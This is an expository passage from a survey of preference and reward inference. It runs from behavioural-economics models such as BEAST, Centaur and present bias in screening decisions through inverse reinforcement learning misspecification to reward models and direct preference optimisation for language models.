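No reward function for money explains both choices if people maximise expected reward. With the reward for nothing set to zero, the first choice implies that r(3,000) is greater than 0.8 × r(4,000). Dividing both sides by four shows that 0.25 × r(3,000) is greater than 0.2 × r(4,000), but the second choice implies the opposite. Adding softmax shocks doesn't help, because people would still choose the option with the higher expected reward more than half the time.

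BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), a model that Ido Erev and colleagues published in 2017, assumes that people add a rough estimate of a gamble's average payoff to the results of a few imagined draws. *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) lists four ways of making the draws. People may use the true probabilities, treat all outcomes as equally likely, notice only whether a payoff is a gain or a loss, or expect the worst. The model then adds random noise.

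In the first question, the last three ways favour the certain 3,000. In the second, both gambles have the same worst outcome, and treating outcomes as equally likely favours the 4,000. BEAST can therefore reproduce the majority choice in both questions. According to *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025), BEAST reproduces 14 known anomalies of this kind and has won two international prediction competitions.

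In these competitions, researchers predict how often people will choose each of two gambles in problems the researchers have not seen. Each person faces the same pair 25 times, and after the first few rounds they learn what both gambles paid. Their choices don't change what they are offered or what they find out, so the task is repeated but not sequential in the way that engine replacement is.

Machine learning alone did less well in the first competition, in 2015. In *Behavior-Based Machine-Learning*, Noti, Levi and colleagues (2016) found that a standard learning algorithm beat all the other learning-based entries when it was given features from the psychology behind the organisers' baseline model. BEAST-GB, the best-known hybrid, follows the same approach and won the 2018 competition. Its inputs include BEAST's prediction, psychological features and a description of the two gambles. It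 combines them using gradient boosting, which builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors left by the trees before it.

*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (2019) also tested BEAST as an input on 230 problems without feedback, where it should have been at a disadvantage because its main assumptions are about feedback. The predictions had an *equivalent number of observations* of 16.75, meaning they were about as accurate as running the experiment on 17 people and using their average to predict the next person.

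*Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) uses the theory at a different stage, training a neural network first on choices simulated by BEAST and then on human choices. The simulation requires no participants, and the network needs fewer human choices to correct the theory than to learn everything from scratch.

### Networks fitted to learning tasks

In a common laboratory task, a person repeatedly chooses between two buttons that pay out with unknown probabilities. Psychologists usually explain the choices with a learning rule, in which each payment raises the estimated value of the button that produced it. A *recurrent network* predicts the next choice without such a rule built in. It bases each prediction on a few numbers that summarise the past, which it updates after every choice and payment.

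Amir Dezfouli and colleagues (2019), in *Models that learn how humans learn*, fitted a recurrent neural network to the choices of 101 people who repeatedly pressed one of two buttons to earn rewards. About two thirds of them had depression or bipolar disorder. The network predicted the choices of people left out of the fitting better than standard learning rules did. It also captured a tendency to alternate between the buttons, which those rules had missed.

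In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (2025), Li Ji-An, Marcus Benna and Marcelo Mattar found that networks with just one to four units often predicted choices better than the classical models. Because these networks have so few units, a researcher can plot how each payment changes the network's state and see what strategy it has learned.

Some of these tasks are sequential. In the *two-step task*, the first choice affects which pair of options comes next, so choosing well requires planning, whereas in the two-button task a choice affects only what the person learns. In both tasks, the experimenter sets the payments, and the network describes how people respond to them without inferring what else they may want.

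### Centaur

Marcel Binz and colleagues took this approach furthest in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They collected 160 psychology experiments with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices, and wrote out each participant's session as text. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to predict the choices, and called the result Centaur. The collection mixes one-off gambles, memory tests, two-button tasks and the two-step task, so a good average score is little evidence that Centaur predicts sequential decisions well.

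Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on participants they had kept out of training and scored it by the average negative log-probability of the actual choices, for which lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, the original Llama 0.58 and the models psychologists had designed for each experiment 0.56. These scores correspond to geometric average probabilities for the actual choice of 64, 56 and 57 per cent respectively. Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one experiment. It also kept its lead when the researchers changed the story in the two-step task from spaceships to magic carpets, and when they added a third option to the two-button task.

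Critics have asked whether Centaur predicts people's behavior for the right reasons. In *Centaur: A Model without a Theory* (2025), Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported that Centaur could recall 256 digits in a memory test, while most people recall about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions in some tasks with a request to choose option A. Centaur often still gave the answer that was correct under the original instructions, which suggests that it relied on patterns in the text around the task.

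In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), Sabrina Namazova and colleagues had Centaur complete whole experiments by itself, and its behaviour differed systematically from people's. Centaur can still score highly at predicting single choices because, in the original tests, it saw everything the person had done so far, and someone's last few choices are a very good guide to the next one. When Centaur generates the whole session, it bases later choices on its own earlier ones, including its mistakes.

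The tests with new stories and a third option show that Centaur didn't just memorise its training data, which was the simplest criticism. The other criticisms remain, because a model can transfer well between similar experiments and still fail when it is instructed to do something unusual.

### Measuring completeness and transfer

A raw score such as 0.44 is hard to judge without knowing how much anyone could have predicted. Drew Fudenberg, Jon Kleinberg, Annie Liang and Sendhil Mullainathan, in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models* (2022), compare a model's error with two others. One is the error of a naive rule, and the other is the smallest error that any model could achieve with the same information:

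completeness = (naive error − model error) / (naive error − smallest error)

In the machine owner's record of 200 months, an analyst who ignores the machine's condition and predicts a 30 per cent chance of replacement every month has an error of 122.2, measured by the negative log-likelihood. The best predictions based on condition are the observed replacement rates of 10 and 50 per cent. They still have an error of 101.8, because condition alone is not enough to predict which worn machines she will replace. The model with a replacement cost of 4.00 has an error of 103.0, so it achieves 19.2 of the possible 20.4 reduction in error, a completeness of 94 per cent. With a replacement cost of 3.00, its completeness is 81 per cent.

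An analyst with many observations of each situation can estimate the smallest achievable prediction error from the average behaviour in each. With fewer observations, the analyst can approximate that error using a flexible machine-learning model. Fudenberg and colleagues found that prospect theory was about 95 per cent complete when predicting how much money people considered equal in value to a simple gamble. Machine learning could therefore improve those predictions very little, even if the remaining errors were large.

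Completeness depends on what information can be used to make the prediction. If the analyst also knew the owner's past choices, the smallest possible error might fall, which would make the same model less complete. A comparison between Centaur and a theory that uses only the current problem therefore partly measures the value of knowing the person's history.

A complete model can also be wrong about new circumstances. The forward-looking and short-sighted models of the machine owner are both 100 per cent complete, but they predict different responses to a higher price.

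Isaiah Andrews and colleagues proposed a way to measure how well a model predicts in a new domain in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2022). The analyst fits the model in one domain, such as one group of people facing one set of gambles, and measures its error in another. Repeating this over many pairs of domains gives a range within which the error in a new domain should fall, provided the new domain is drawn the same way as the others. They compared standard economic models with flexible algorithms such as random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. The algorithms predicted better than the economic models within a domain but worse across domains.

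One reason is that a random forest averages outcomes from its training data, so if no one in that data valued a gamble at more than $10, it can't predict a value of $50. A formula for the reward can predict values above $10, though those predictions may be wrong.

The field tests fit this result. The Mexican and pension models successfully predicted behaviour under payments that nobody in the data had received, because those payments worked through income, which was already in the data. The railway forecast failed for people who walked to the station, because the data lacked some of what mattered about that option. An inferred reward helps with prediction when the model already contains the variables needed to describe the change. None of the prediction contests included a change as large as a new subsidy, so we can infer little from Centaur's lead over psychological models about how it would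 have done in Mexico.

### Prediction and explanation

An accurate predictor can still help researchers find an explanation. Binz and colleagues tried this with the language model Centaur, using an experiment in which people chose between two products based on expert ratings. They asked another language model to describe the participants' strategy, turned the description into a formula, and looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula didn't. They used those choices to revise the formula, which then predicted about as well as Centaur.

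This won't always work, because some accurate predictors have no readable equivalent. Suppose that a choice depends on 20 yes-or-no features, and the person says yes exactly when an odd number of them are present. A network with one layer of 20 units can represent this rule perfectly. A decision tree would have to test one feature at a time, and until it had tested all 20, yes and no would remain equally likely. A perfectly accurate tree therefore needs 2²⁰ endpoints, or more than a million. A tree with 1,000 endpoints can determine the answer for at most 1,000 of the million or so combinations, so it is right barely more than half the time.

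The result depends on what counts as readable. The rule about odd numbers takes one sentence to explain and looks unreadable only when written as a tree. But a researcher who has only the network may have no practical way to find that sentence. There is also no particular reason to think that people's choices follow such an awkward rule, and the four-unit networks suggest that in some laboratory tasks they don't.

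## Separating preferences from beliefs and mistakes

If a person is misinformed or plans badly, most of the estimators described so far treat her errors as part of her reward.

Suppose the machine owner moved to lighter work a year ago. Now a good machine that she keeps has an even chance of staying good, but she still replaces 10 per cent of good machines and 50 per cent of worn ones. Invoices show that a replacement costs 3.65. Two explanations fit her choices perfectly.

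| | Ordinary reward, wrong beliefs | Unusual reward, correct beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying good, as she sees it | 0% | 50% |
| Cost of running a good machine | 0 | 0.72 |
| Cost of running a worn machine | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Replacements now (good, worn) | 10%, 50% | 10%, 50% |
| Replacements once she knows the true rate of wear | 6.7%, 64% | 10%, 50% |

In the first column, she hasn't noticed that her machines last longer. In the second, she has noticed, but she still replaces good machines as often as before because she dislikes running them, for a reason that doesn't appear in the accounts. The last row shows that a leaflet about wear would change her behaviour only in the first case.

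### What rational expectations assumes away

An analyst who assumes rational expectations will always choose the second column, because the assumption sets the owner's beliefs equal to the recorded frequencies. Rawat and Rust call this a strong identifying assumption. Even the two-state machine has nine unknowns: four rewards, four transition probabilities as the owner sees them, and β. Her choices supply only two numbers. Assuming rational expectations fixes the four transition probabilities, since the analyst can count how often machines actually wear out.

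The assumption does not hold when people are ignorant, optimistic or slow to update their beliefs after a change. It also does not hold when the person knows more than the analyst. An owner who can hear a bearing starting to fail has a better forecast for that machine than the average in the records, and the analyst will mistake her early replacement for a preference for new machines.

The usual defence of assuming accurate beliefs is that people learn the true probabilities when they face the same decision often and mistakes have serious consequences. This is plausible for Harold Zurcher, who had seen many engines wear out. It is less plausible for someone who retires only once, or who must decide about a treatment she has never had.

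### Tennis serves

Professional tennis should suit that defence very well, since players serve thousands of times for large prizes. The analyst can also reasonably claim to know the reward, which is rare. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, assumed that the server wants to win the service game, which goes to the first player with at least four points and a lead of two. With the reward fixed, they could use the choices to infer beliefs instead.

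The server aims each serve to the receiver's left, right or body, and gets a second serve if the first one misses. The transition probabilities are the chances that a serve in each direction lands in, and that the server wins the rally if it does. Anderson and colleagues let these depend on the score and on the directions of the previous two first serves, because a player may serve better when he repeats a recent movement. They first estimated the probabilities from the recorded outcomes of matches between top players. They then re-estimated them, requiring that the server's choices be sensible given the probabilities, and interpreted this second set as his beliefs.

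A player who expects to win more often by serving left than right should always serve left. If he mixes the two, either taste shocks sway him or he thinks the directions are equally good. The estimated size of the taste shocks, σ, was close to zero, so in the model the mixing comes almost entirely from beliefs. But the recorded outcomes differed greatly between directions.

The table gives the percentage of service games won on hard courts. The two middle columns use the beliefs inferred for a server who plans the whole game and for one who thinks only about the current point. In the last column, the server plans the whole game using the probabilities estimated from outcomes.

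| Server and receiver | Actual | Beliefs if he plans the game | Beliefs if he plans the point | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federer to Nadal | 79.6 | 74.9 | 83.0 | 89.4 |
| Nadal to Federer | 78.6 | 64.1 | 80.7 | 88.4 |
| Nadal to Djokovic | 71.2 | 65.0 | 70.6 | 91.6 |
| Djokovic to Nadal | 82.9 | 79.7 | 85.0 | 93.7 |
| Murray to Djokovic | 72.1 | 58.4 | 71.8 | 86.9 |

If Nadal planned the whole game, his serves to Federer would make sense only if he were strangely pessimistic about serving to him. If he planned one point at a time, his beliefs would imply about the right number of wins but would still be wrong about which direction is best. So even when the reward is known, the inferred beliefs depend on how far ahead the analyst thinks the player looks. Among ten pairs of players, the whole-game model best accounted for one pair, the single-point model for four, and a model that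 considers only the current serve for three. For the other two pairs, a plain description of behaviour did better than all three models.

Anderson and colleagues conclude that the players' main problem is wrong beliefs rather than short-sightedness. A server who used the probabilities estimated from outcomes but planned only one point at a time would do almost as well as one who planned the whole game. Federer would win 89.4 per cent of his service games against Nadal with either plan. The gains are large partly because small advantages accumulate over a game. A player who raises his chance of winning each point from 50 to 55 per cent raises his chance of winning the game from 50 to about 62 per cent.

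One reason to doubt gains as large as 20 percentage points is that picking the direction with the best estimated results partly means picking lucky estimates. Anderson and colleagues tested their plans against 500 random variations of the probabilities, and the gains persisted. However, they centred those variations on the same estimates that had produced the plans, so the test doesn't remove the bias. Choosing a plan from half of the matches and scoring it on the other half would be more convincing.

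A referee also objected that players have private information, such as how a shoulder feels that day. Anderson and colleagues reply that their plans win more often on average even without that information. They assume that a serve direction would keep its recorded success rate if the player used it more. But if he serves left mainly when left looks promising, that rate would fall as he served left more often. Receivers would also adapt to a predictable server, as the paper acknowledges, and nobody has tried the plans in a real match.

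Other researchers have found play much closer to optimal. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, examined nearly half a million serves and report that men's win rates fit the theory of optimal mixing very closely. Anderson and colleagues attribute such results to pooling serves regardless of the directions of earlier serves. When they ignored earlier directions, they could reject equal chances of winning the point across serve directions for only two of their ten pairs. But when they tested directly whether earlier directions affected outcomes, they found an effect in only two pairs, and only barely. Their study is therefore a good example of how to infer beliefs from a known reward, but weaker evidence that the world's best players hold wrong beliefs.

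### Asking people what they believe

An analyst can also ask people what they believe. In a 2008 study of contraception, Adeline Delavande asked women how likely they thought pregnancy and various side effects were with each method, and used their answers in place of the true probabilities when she estimated their preferences. Wilbert van der Klaauw (2012) used a model in which people plan ahead, and combined data on teachers' career choices with their earlier statements about what they expected to be doing.

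Asking the machine owner how likely a good machine is to stay good if she keeps it would decide between the two columns. With the replacement cost known, the inferred cost of running a good machine is 1.45 times the probability she states, so an answer of zero gives the ordinary reward and an answer of one half gives the unusual one. But people often say "fifty-fifty" when they mean they have no idea, and an analyst who took that literally would again infer the strange dislike of good machines. In a larger problem, the analyst would also need an answer for every state and action, including those the person has never thought about.

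People's answers can also differ from what guides their behaviour. Sandholtz, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve*, asked eight college players to mark the best spots to aim at, then recorded where 567 serves landed. In 57 of 64 combinations of player, court region and first or second serve, the marked spot was closer to the lines, and so riskier, than the centre of the player's serves. The serves were centred nearer than the marked spots to the best target that the researchers calculated from each player's accuracy. An analyst who trusted the marked spots would have overestimated the risks the players took. The experiment is only indirect evidence about surveys of beliefs, because it elicited targets rather than probabilities and some players watched others choose.

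A stronger design is to change people's beliefs and measure how their choices respond. Matthew Wiswall and Basit Zafar (2015) asked students what they expected to earn with different degrees, told them what graduates actually earned, and asked again. Students revised their expectations, and some changed the subject they intended to study. Since learning what other people earn shouldn't change how much a student enjoys economics, the response helps separate the effect of expected earnings from the effect of taste.

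### Present bias and mammograms

Someone may have correct beliefs and still not carry out her own plans. Economists usually model this with the extra discount factor b from the earlier discussion of present bias. They call the model the beta-delta formula, where their beta is b here and their delta is β. The person values a stream of rewards at

r₀ + b(βr₁ + β²r₂ + β³r₃ + …)

Suppose the time and discomfort of a mammogram lower a woman's utility by 6, and the health benefit raises it by 10 a year later. If b is 0.5, β is 0.9 and we ignore taste shocks, going today is worth −6 + 0.45 × 10 = −1.5, so she stays at home. She now values going next year at 0.45 × (−6 + 9) = 1.35, so she plans to go then. But next year she faces the same calculation and stays at home again.

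We also don't know whether she expects this. We write b̃ for the value of b that she thinks she will have in future. A *naive* woman, with b̃ = 1, expects to keep her appointment, while one with b̃ = b knows that she won't. This belief affects what she does now, because the value of waiting depends on what she expects to do later.

In *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (2015), Hanming Fang and Yang Wang adapted Hotz and Miller's method to estimate b, b̃ and β from mammography decisions in the Health and Retirement Study, a survey that follows older Americans. In their model, a woman repeatedly decides whether to be screened, weighing the immediate drawbacks against the effect on her future health and survival.

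Their identification argument relied on exclusion restrictions, in this case variables that affect a woman's future health but not her reward this year. The age her parents reached might qualify. Fang and Wang found evidence of both present bias (b was below 1) and naivety (the women expected to be less biased in future than they were).

Fang and Wang claimed that their model was "generically" identified, which usually means that the data determine the parameters except in a negligible set of special cases. In a 2020 comment, Abbring and Daljord showed that Fang and Wang's definition was too weak to guarantee this. They constructed two models that satisfied it, one identified everywhere and the other nowhere, and concluded that the proposition implied nothing about identification. The estimates could still be close to the truth, but the proposition doesn't rule out that quite different values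 of b, b̃ and β would fit the data equally well.

Mistaken beliefs can lead to the same choice as present bias. A woman with no present bias who thinks the benefit is 5 rather than 10 values going today at −6 + 0.9 × 5, which is again −1.5. A woman with correct beliefs and no present bias gets the same value if she dislikes the procedure more and puts its cost at 10.5. Neither of them plans to go next year, but the present-biased woman does, so data on intentions or advance bookings would help distinguish her from the other two, which attendance data can't do. The remedy also depends on the cause, since the misinformed woman needs better information, while the present-biased one might prefer an appointment that is hard to cancel.

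### Planners and rewards

Wrong beliefs and present bias are two ways people depart from perfect planning. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann consider an analyst who allows for every possible departure. They define a *planner* as any rule that turns a reward into a policy. A planner and a reward together explain a person's behaviour if the planner turns that reward into her policy.

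Every policy has many such explanations. For someone who keeps good machines and replaces worn ones, they include the following.

- She plans perfectly, and her reward is 1 for whatever she actually does in each state and 0 for anything else.
- She plans as badly as possible, always choosing the worst action, and her reward is −1 for what she does and 0 for anything else.
- Her planner ignores rewards and produces this policy regardless, and her reward is zero everywhere.

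Any reward can explain any policy, since some planner turns that reward into that policy. Nobody would believe these explanations of a real person, but Armstrong and Mindermann proved that preferring the simplest explanation that fits doesn't rule them out. They measured simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object.

The proof relies on the fact that any planner and reward that explain a policy can be run to produce it. Together they therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Each explanation in the list consists of that shortest program plus a few fixed lines, such as "reward 1 for the action this policy takes", so its length is within a small constant of the shortest possible. The true explanation must also record which parts of the behaviour come from biases and which from desires. Armstrong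 and Mindermann argue, less formally, that this extra information probably makes it longer.

#### How far the argument reaches

This ambiguity is worse than the one from reward shaping, which the analyst can remove by observing the same person in two sufficiently different environments. Reversing both the planner and the reward leaves behaviour unchanged in every environment. An owner who wants low costs and minimises them will always act like one who wants high costs but consistently chooses the actions that minimise them.

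The other explanations in the list are easier to rule out. If many people share a planner but have different rewards, a planner that ignores rewards can't explain why their policies differ. The perfect planner can, but each person's reward must then separately encode the effects of biases they all share, and this repetition makes the explanation longer if the analyst has to write out each reward in full. Neither problem affects the reversed explanation. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, up to a constant. An analyst could choose a language in which human-like planners are very short, but that choice would itself be an assumption about people.

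Choosing between explanations that fit the observed behaviour equally well therefore requires further assumptions, which Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*. The analyst might assume that people usually do well at simple, familiar tasks, that regret indicates a mistake, or that someone playing for money in a laboratory wants more of it. Any one of these is enough to reject the explanation that the owner loves costs, at least as a general account of her behaviour.

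Economists already rely on assumptions of this kind. An invoice for a replacement machine supplies part of the reward, a survey supplies beliefs, and an experiment that gives people information shows which choices depended on ignorance. This evidence can decide between the two explanations of the machine owner's choices at the start of this section. But the invoice is useful only because the analyst assumes that paying money makes an action less rewarding. Few would dispute this assumption, though the owner's choices don't prove it. The theorem therefore doesn't invalidate ordinary structural estimates, which depend on an assumed planner. However, it shows that a good fit can't justify the choice of planner when every alternative is allowed.

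### How much a wrong model of behaviour matters

Every assumed planner is wrong to some extent, so analysts need to know how quickly the resulting errors grow. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate study cases where the analyst assumes one model of behaviour but the person follows another. Skalse and Abate call the analyst's model robust if the inferred reward always agrees with the true one in the respect that matters, for instance by ranking all policies in the same order.

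The softmax model is robust to a wrong σ, since this only rescales the rewards. If the analyst only wants a best policy, the model can be wrong in many more ways, as long as the person's most frequent action in each state is the best one. But Skalse and Abate show that the standard models aren't robust to a wrong discount factor β or wrong transition probabilities. In a follow-up paper, they found that except in trivial environments, the inferred reward can be badly wrong however close the assumed β is to the true one.

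Reward shaping explains this result. Suppose the owner's true β is 0.9, the analyst uses 0.8, and her true reward includes k times the earlier shaping term. That term adds 0.9 whenever she will have a worn machine next period and subtracts 1 whenever she starts a period with one. She behaves the same way for every k, so the analyst infers the same reward. But the two parts of the term don't cancel at his discount factor, so as k grows, the true reward moves further from anything he would infer.

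Knowing the replacement cost from an invoice limits the error. With that cost fixed at 3.65 in both states, using 0.8 instead of 0.9 raises each inferred running cost by only 0.16. The worst case arises when the analyst knows nothing about the reward, which is more common in machine learning than in economics.

Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan compared the worst case with more typical ones in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2023). They proved that a tiny, maliciously chosen bias in behaviour can produce an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. This can happen when an action is rare. If an owner replaces one good machine in 100,000 but the analyst's model of her biases predicts one in 1,000, her behaviour and the prediction differ in fewer than 0.1 per cent of decisions, yet the implied difference in value between keeping and replacing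 changes by 4.6σ.

They also found that the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of behaviour if the log-probability of the person's choices is strongly concave in the reward parameters. This means that it has a single peak and falls away steeply on every side, so moving the peak a long way takes a large change in behaviour. The softmax formula for a one-off choice has this shape if the reward is a weighted sum of features, the features vary enough and no choice is nearly certain. Hong and colleagues checked their results in simulated tasks and with human data. Their work gives some reason to think that better models of human biases will lead to more accurate reward estimates, though not in every case.

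### Learning the biases

Assumptions about people's biases may be wrong, so researchers could try to learn the biases from data instead. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 with simulated people moving around a grid, some of whom were short-sighted, overconfident or present-biased. They trained a neural network to act as the planner, turning a map and a reward into a policy.

Shah and colleagues had to add an assumption, because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. In one version, the network first learned the planner from tasks with known rewards, then used it to infer rewards in new tasks. In the other, no rewards were known, so they trained the network to plan almost optimally before adjusting the planner and the reward together. Learning the planner sometimes gave better inferred rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm,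 and the resulting loss outweighed the gain from learning the biases. They recommended combining learning with what researchers already know about human biases.

A more limited approach is to estimate a few specific biases alongside the reward. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) does this for language models playing three games in which self-interest conflicts with the common good. The reward weighs the player's own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. Separate parameters allow for discounting, planning only one step ahead, repeating the last action and occasional choices that ignore value.

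This model predicted unseen choices better than one that assumed optimal planning, and a version fitted to one game retained some predictive power in the others. Preferences estimated from 15 standard questionnaires and choice tasks did not consistently predict play. Better prediction doesn't prove that the model separated preferences from mistakes correctly, because its extra parameters make it more flexible. The experiment has a partial check that studies of people usually lack, because the researchers had instructed the language models to adopt 24 different sets of priorities. The inferred preferences broadly reflected those priorities.

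Inattention is hard to distinguish from indifference. Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the mug away from a laptop and forget about the person sitting nearby. Her demonstrations would then suggest that she doesn't care whether the robot comes close to people. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) models each feature's effect on choice as the product of its weight in the reward and the attention she gives it. A product of zero could mean either that she doesn't care about the feature or that she didn't pay attention to it.

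Their robot first looks for features that the demonstrations controlled poorly, and uses a language model to identify which features are irrelevant to the task. It keeps its estimates for the well-controlled features and discards those for the poorly controlled ones. Then it shows the person pairs of movements that differ in the poorly controlled features, tells her what to look at, and asks which she prefers. In simulations with few questions, this beat a standard method of choosing questions by up to 30.8 per cent. Both the targeted questions and the explanations also helped significantly in a study with human users. To separate preferences from mistakes, the method assumes that people attend to what the robot points out and that the language model correctly identifies which features matter.

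### People who are still learning

The models above assume that a person's biases stay fixed while the analyst watches, but a newcomer makes mistakes that disappear with practice. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer from someone who is still learning what she likes, such as a viewer who tries several kinds of film before settling on thrillers. The observer sees her choices but not the rewards she experiences.

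They first assume only that the viewer is a *no-regret* learner, meaning that her average loss compared with always making the best choice shrinks towards zero over time. The observer can then do nearly as well as she does by predicting that her most recent choice is best. But no method can guarantee that the observer learns how much better that choice is than the others. Once she watches only thrillers, for example, her choices look the same whether she finds comedies slightly worse or unbearable.

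Alternatively, we can assume that she chooses by the softmax formula, using reward estimates that converge to the true rewards. Her less-preferred choices then remain informative, and the choices she made while confused become a shrinking share of the record. Suppose she truly values thrillers 2.20 above comedies, with σ = 1, but is indifferent for her first 100 films. After 1,000 films, about 14 per cent will have been comedies, which implies a difference of 1.82. After 10,000, the share falls to 10.4 per cent and the implied difference rises to 2.15.

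Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this averaging works for one-off choices if the observer knows σ and the sum of the rewards, and that a similar method works for sequences of decisions. In a sequence, the method recovers Q rather than the reward, so the observer still has to separate the immediate reward from the value of future rewards. It is still a conjecture that an observer can match the person's eventual choice probabilities at the desired rate.

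Both assumptions require the viewer to eventually learn well enough. A viewer who saw one bad comedy at the start and never tried another might satisfy neither. Her record would look just like that of someone who knows comedies well and dislikes them.

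## Reward models trained on comparisons

The methods described so far infer rewards from what people do, but developers of language models usually ask people for judgements instead. An annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Few people could write a formula for a good answer, but most can say which of two they prefer. The developer then trains a *reward model*, a network that scores each answer, to predict these comparisons.

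### Fitting scores to comparisons

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the usual procedure, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Developers train a language model to imitate good answers, then have it write pairs of answers for people to compare. They fit a reward model to the comparisons and adjust the language model by trial and error until its answers score highly. A penalty keeps it close to the model trained by imitation. Without the penalty, it could drift towards odd answers that the reward model overrates because no annotator saw anything like them.

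Write x for the prompt and y for the answer, so that x is the state and y is the action. The reward model normally follows a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [ exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂)) ]

Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that this is a logit model with two options. The scale σ is fixed at 1, so an answer that scores 1 more than another should win 73 per cent of comparisons, the same share as the better brake-pad supplier. The developer estimates r by maximum likelihood, as Rust did, but r is a neural network rather than a formula with a few parameters.

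### What comparisons determine

Adding the same number to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the predicted comparisons, so the comparisons determine only the differences between those scores. If a recipe scores 3 and medical advice given for a different prompt scores 1, the recipe isn't necessarily the better answer. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding the same number doesn't change the best policy for the language model either. Developers often shift the scores to average zero, but this is only a convention.

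Even for one prompt, the data determine the difference in reward between two answers only if comparisons link them. Suppose annotators compare A with B and C with D, but never compare A or B with C or D. Their choices then don't determine whether A or C has the higher reward. The network will still rank A and C by generalising from similar answers, but the developer can't use these comparisons to check that ranking.

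If everyone prefers A to B, the likelihood keeps rising as the gap between the two options' scores grows, so no finite gap fits best. For this reason, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) add a small penalty on large scores to their analysis in *Distributional Preference Learning*. The size of the gap then depends on the penalty as well as on people's preferences.

### Direct preference optimisation

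Rafailov and colleagues found a way to train the language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. Their method, *direct preference optimisation*, starts from the penalty in the last stage of the usual procedure. For a given prompt, the developer wants probabilities q(y) that maximise

Σ q(y) r(x, y) − λ Σ q(y) log[ q(y) / π_ref(y | x) ]

where the sums run over all possible answers. The *reference policy* π_ref is the language model before this stage, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. (Most papers call it β.) If the reference policy gave every answer the same probability, this would be the entropy objective from the section on the shared model, with λ in place of σ, plus a constant. Setting the derivatives to zero in the same way gives

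π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula for costly attention has the same form, with a person's average choice probabilities in place of the reference policy.

Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which is far too many to compute. But the equation can be solved for the reward:

r(x, y) = λ log[ π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + λ log Z(x)

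The softmax formula for the machine owner rearranges to Q(s, a) = σ log π(a | s) + V(s). In both equations, the quantity of interest is a scaled log-probability plus a number that is the same for every action in the state. Subtracting one answer's reward from another's removes Z(x), just as the Hotz–Miller inversion removes V(s):

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = λ log[ π*(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x) ] − λ log[ π*(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x) ]

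Substituting the right-hand side into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability of each human judgement in terms of the language model's probabilities. The developer can then adjust the language model directly to make the recorded judgements as likely as possible. The more strongly the current model ranks the rejected answer above the preferred one, the more that comparison influences the adjustment. Rafailov and colleagues report that, in tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters, the method did at least as well as reinforcement learning at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding short dialogues.

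How often the trained model gives an answer depends on the reference policy and λ as well as on the annotators' preferences. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers and annotators prefer A in 73 per cent of comparisons, so A's reward is higher by 1. If the reference policy gives each answer half the time and λ is 0.5, the trained model gives A 88 per cent of the time. If the reference policy gives A only 10 per cent of the time, the trained model gives it about 45 per cent of the time, even though annotators usually prefer it.

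Rawat illustrates the inversion with an engine example, treating each decision as a one-off choice. He starts with known rewards, finds the best policy for a given reference policy with λ = 0.5, and then recovers the rewards from the ratio of the two policies.

| | True reward | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|
| Keep, low mileage | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Replace, low mileage | −0.50 | −1.26 |
| Keep, high mileage | 0.20 | 0.30 |
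| Replace, high mileage | −0.50 | −0.40 |

The differences within each state are right, at 1.50 and 0.70. But keeping an engine now appears slightly more rewarding at high mileage than at low mileage, which is false. Comparing the implied scores of answers to different prompts could lead to the same error.

### Judgements and actions

The two inversions use the same algebra for different purposes. Hotz and Miller infer a person's values from her observed policy. In direct preference optimisation, the developer searches for a language model policy whose implied rewards fit human judgements.

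Those judgements have little effect on the annotators themselves. Harold Zurcher had to deal with the breakdown if he kept a bad engine, but an annotator who prefers a confident answer about drug doses won't be taking the drug. She may also favour the longer answer because it looks thorough, or pick one without reading either. Some developers now use a language model to make the comparisons, and Rawat notes that the resulting preferences no longer come from a sample of people.

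The developer chooses the reference policy, which has no counterpart in the machine owner's problem. The implied reward of an answer measures how much more likely the finished model is to give that answer than the reference policy is. The same finished model would therefore imply different rewards with a different reference policy.

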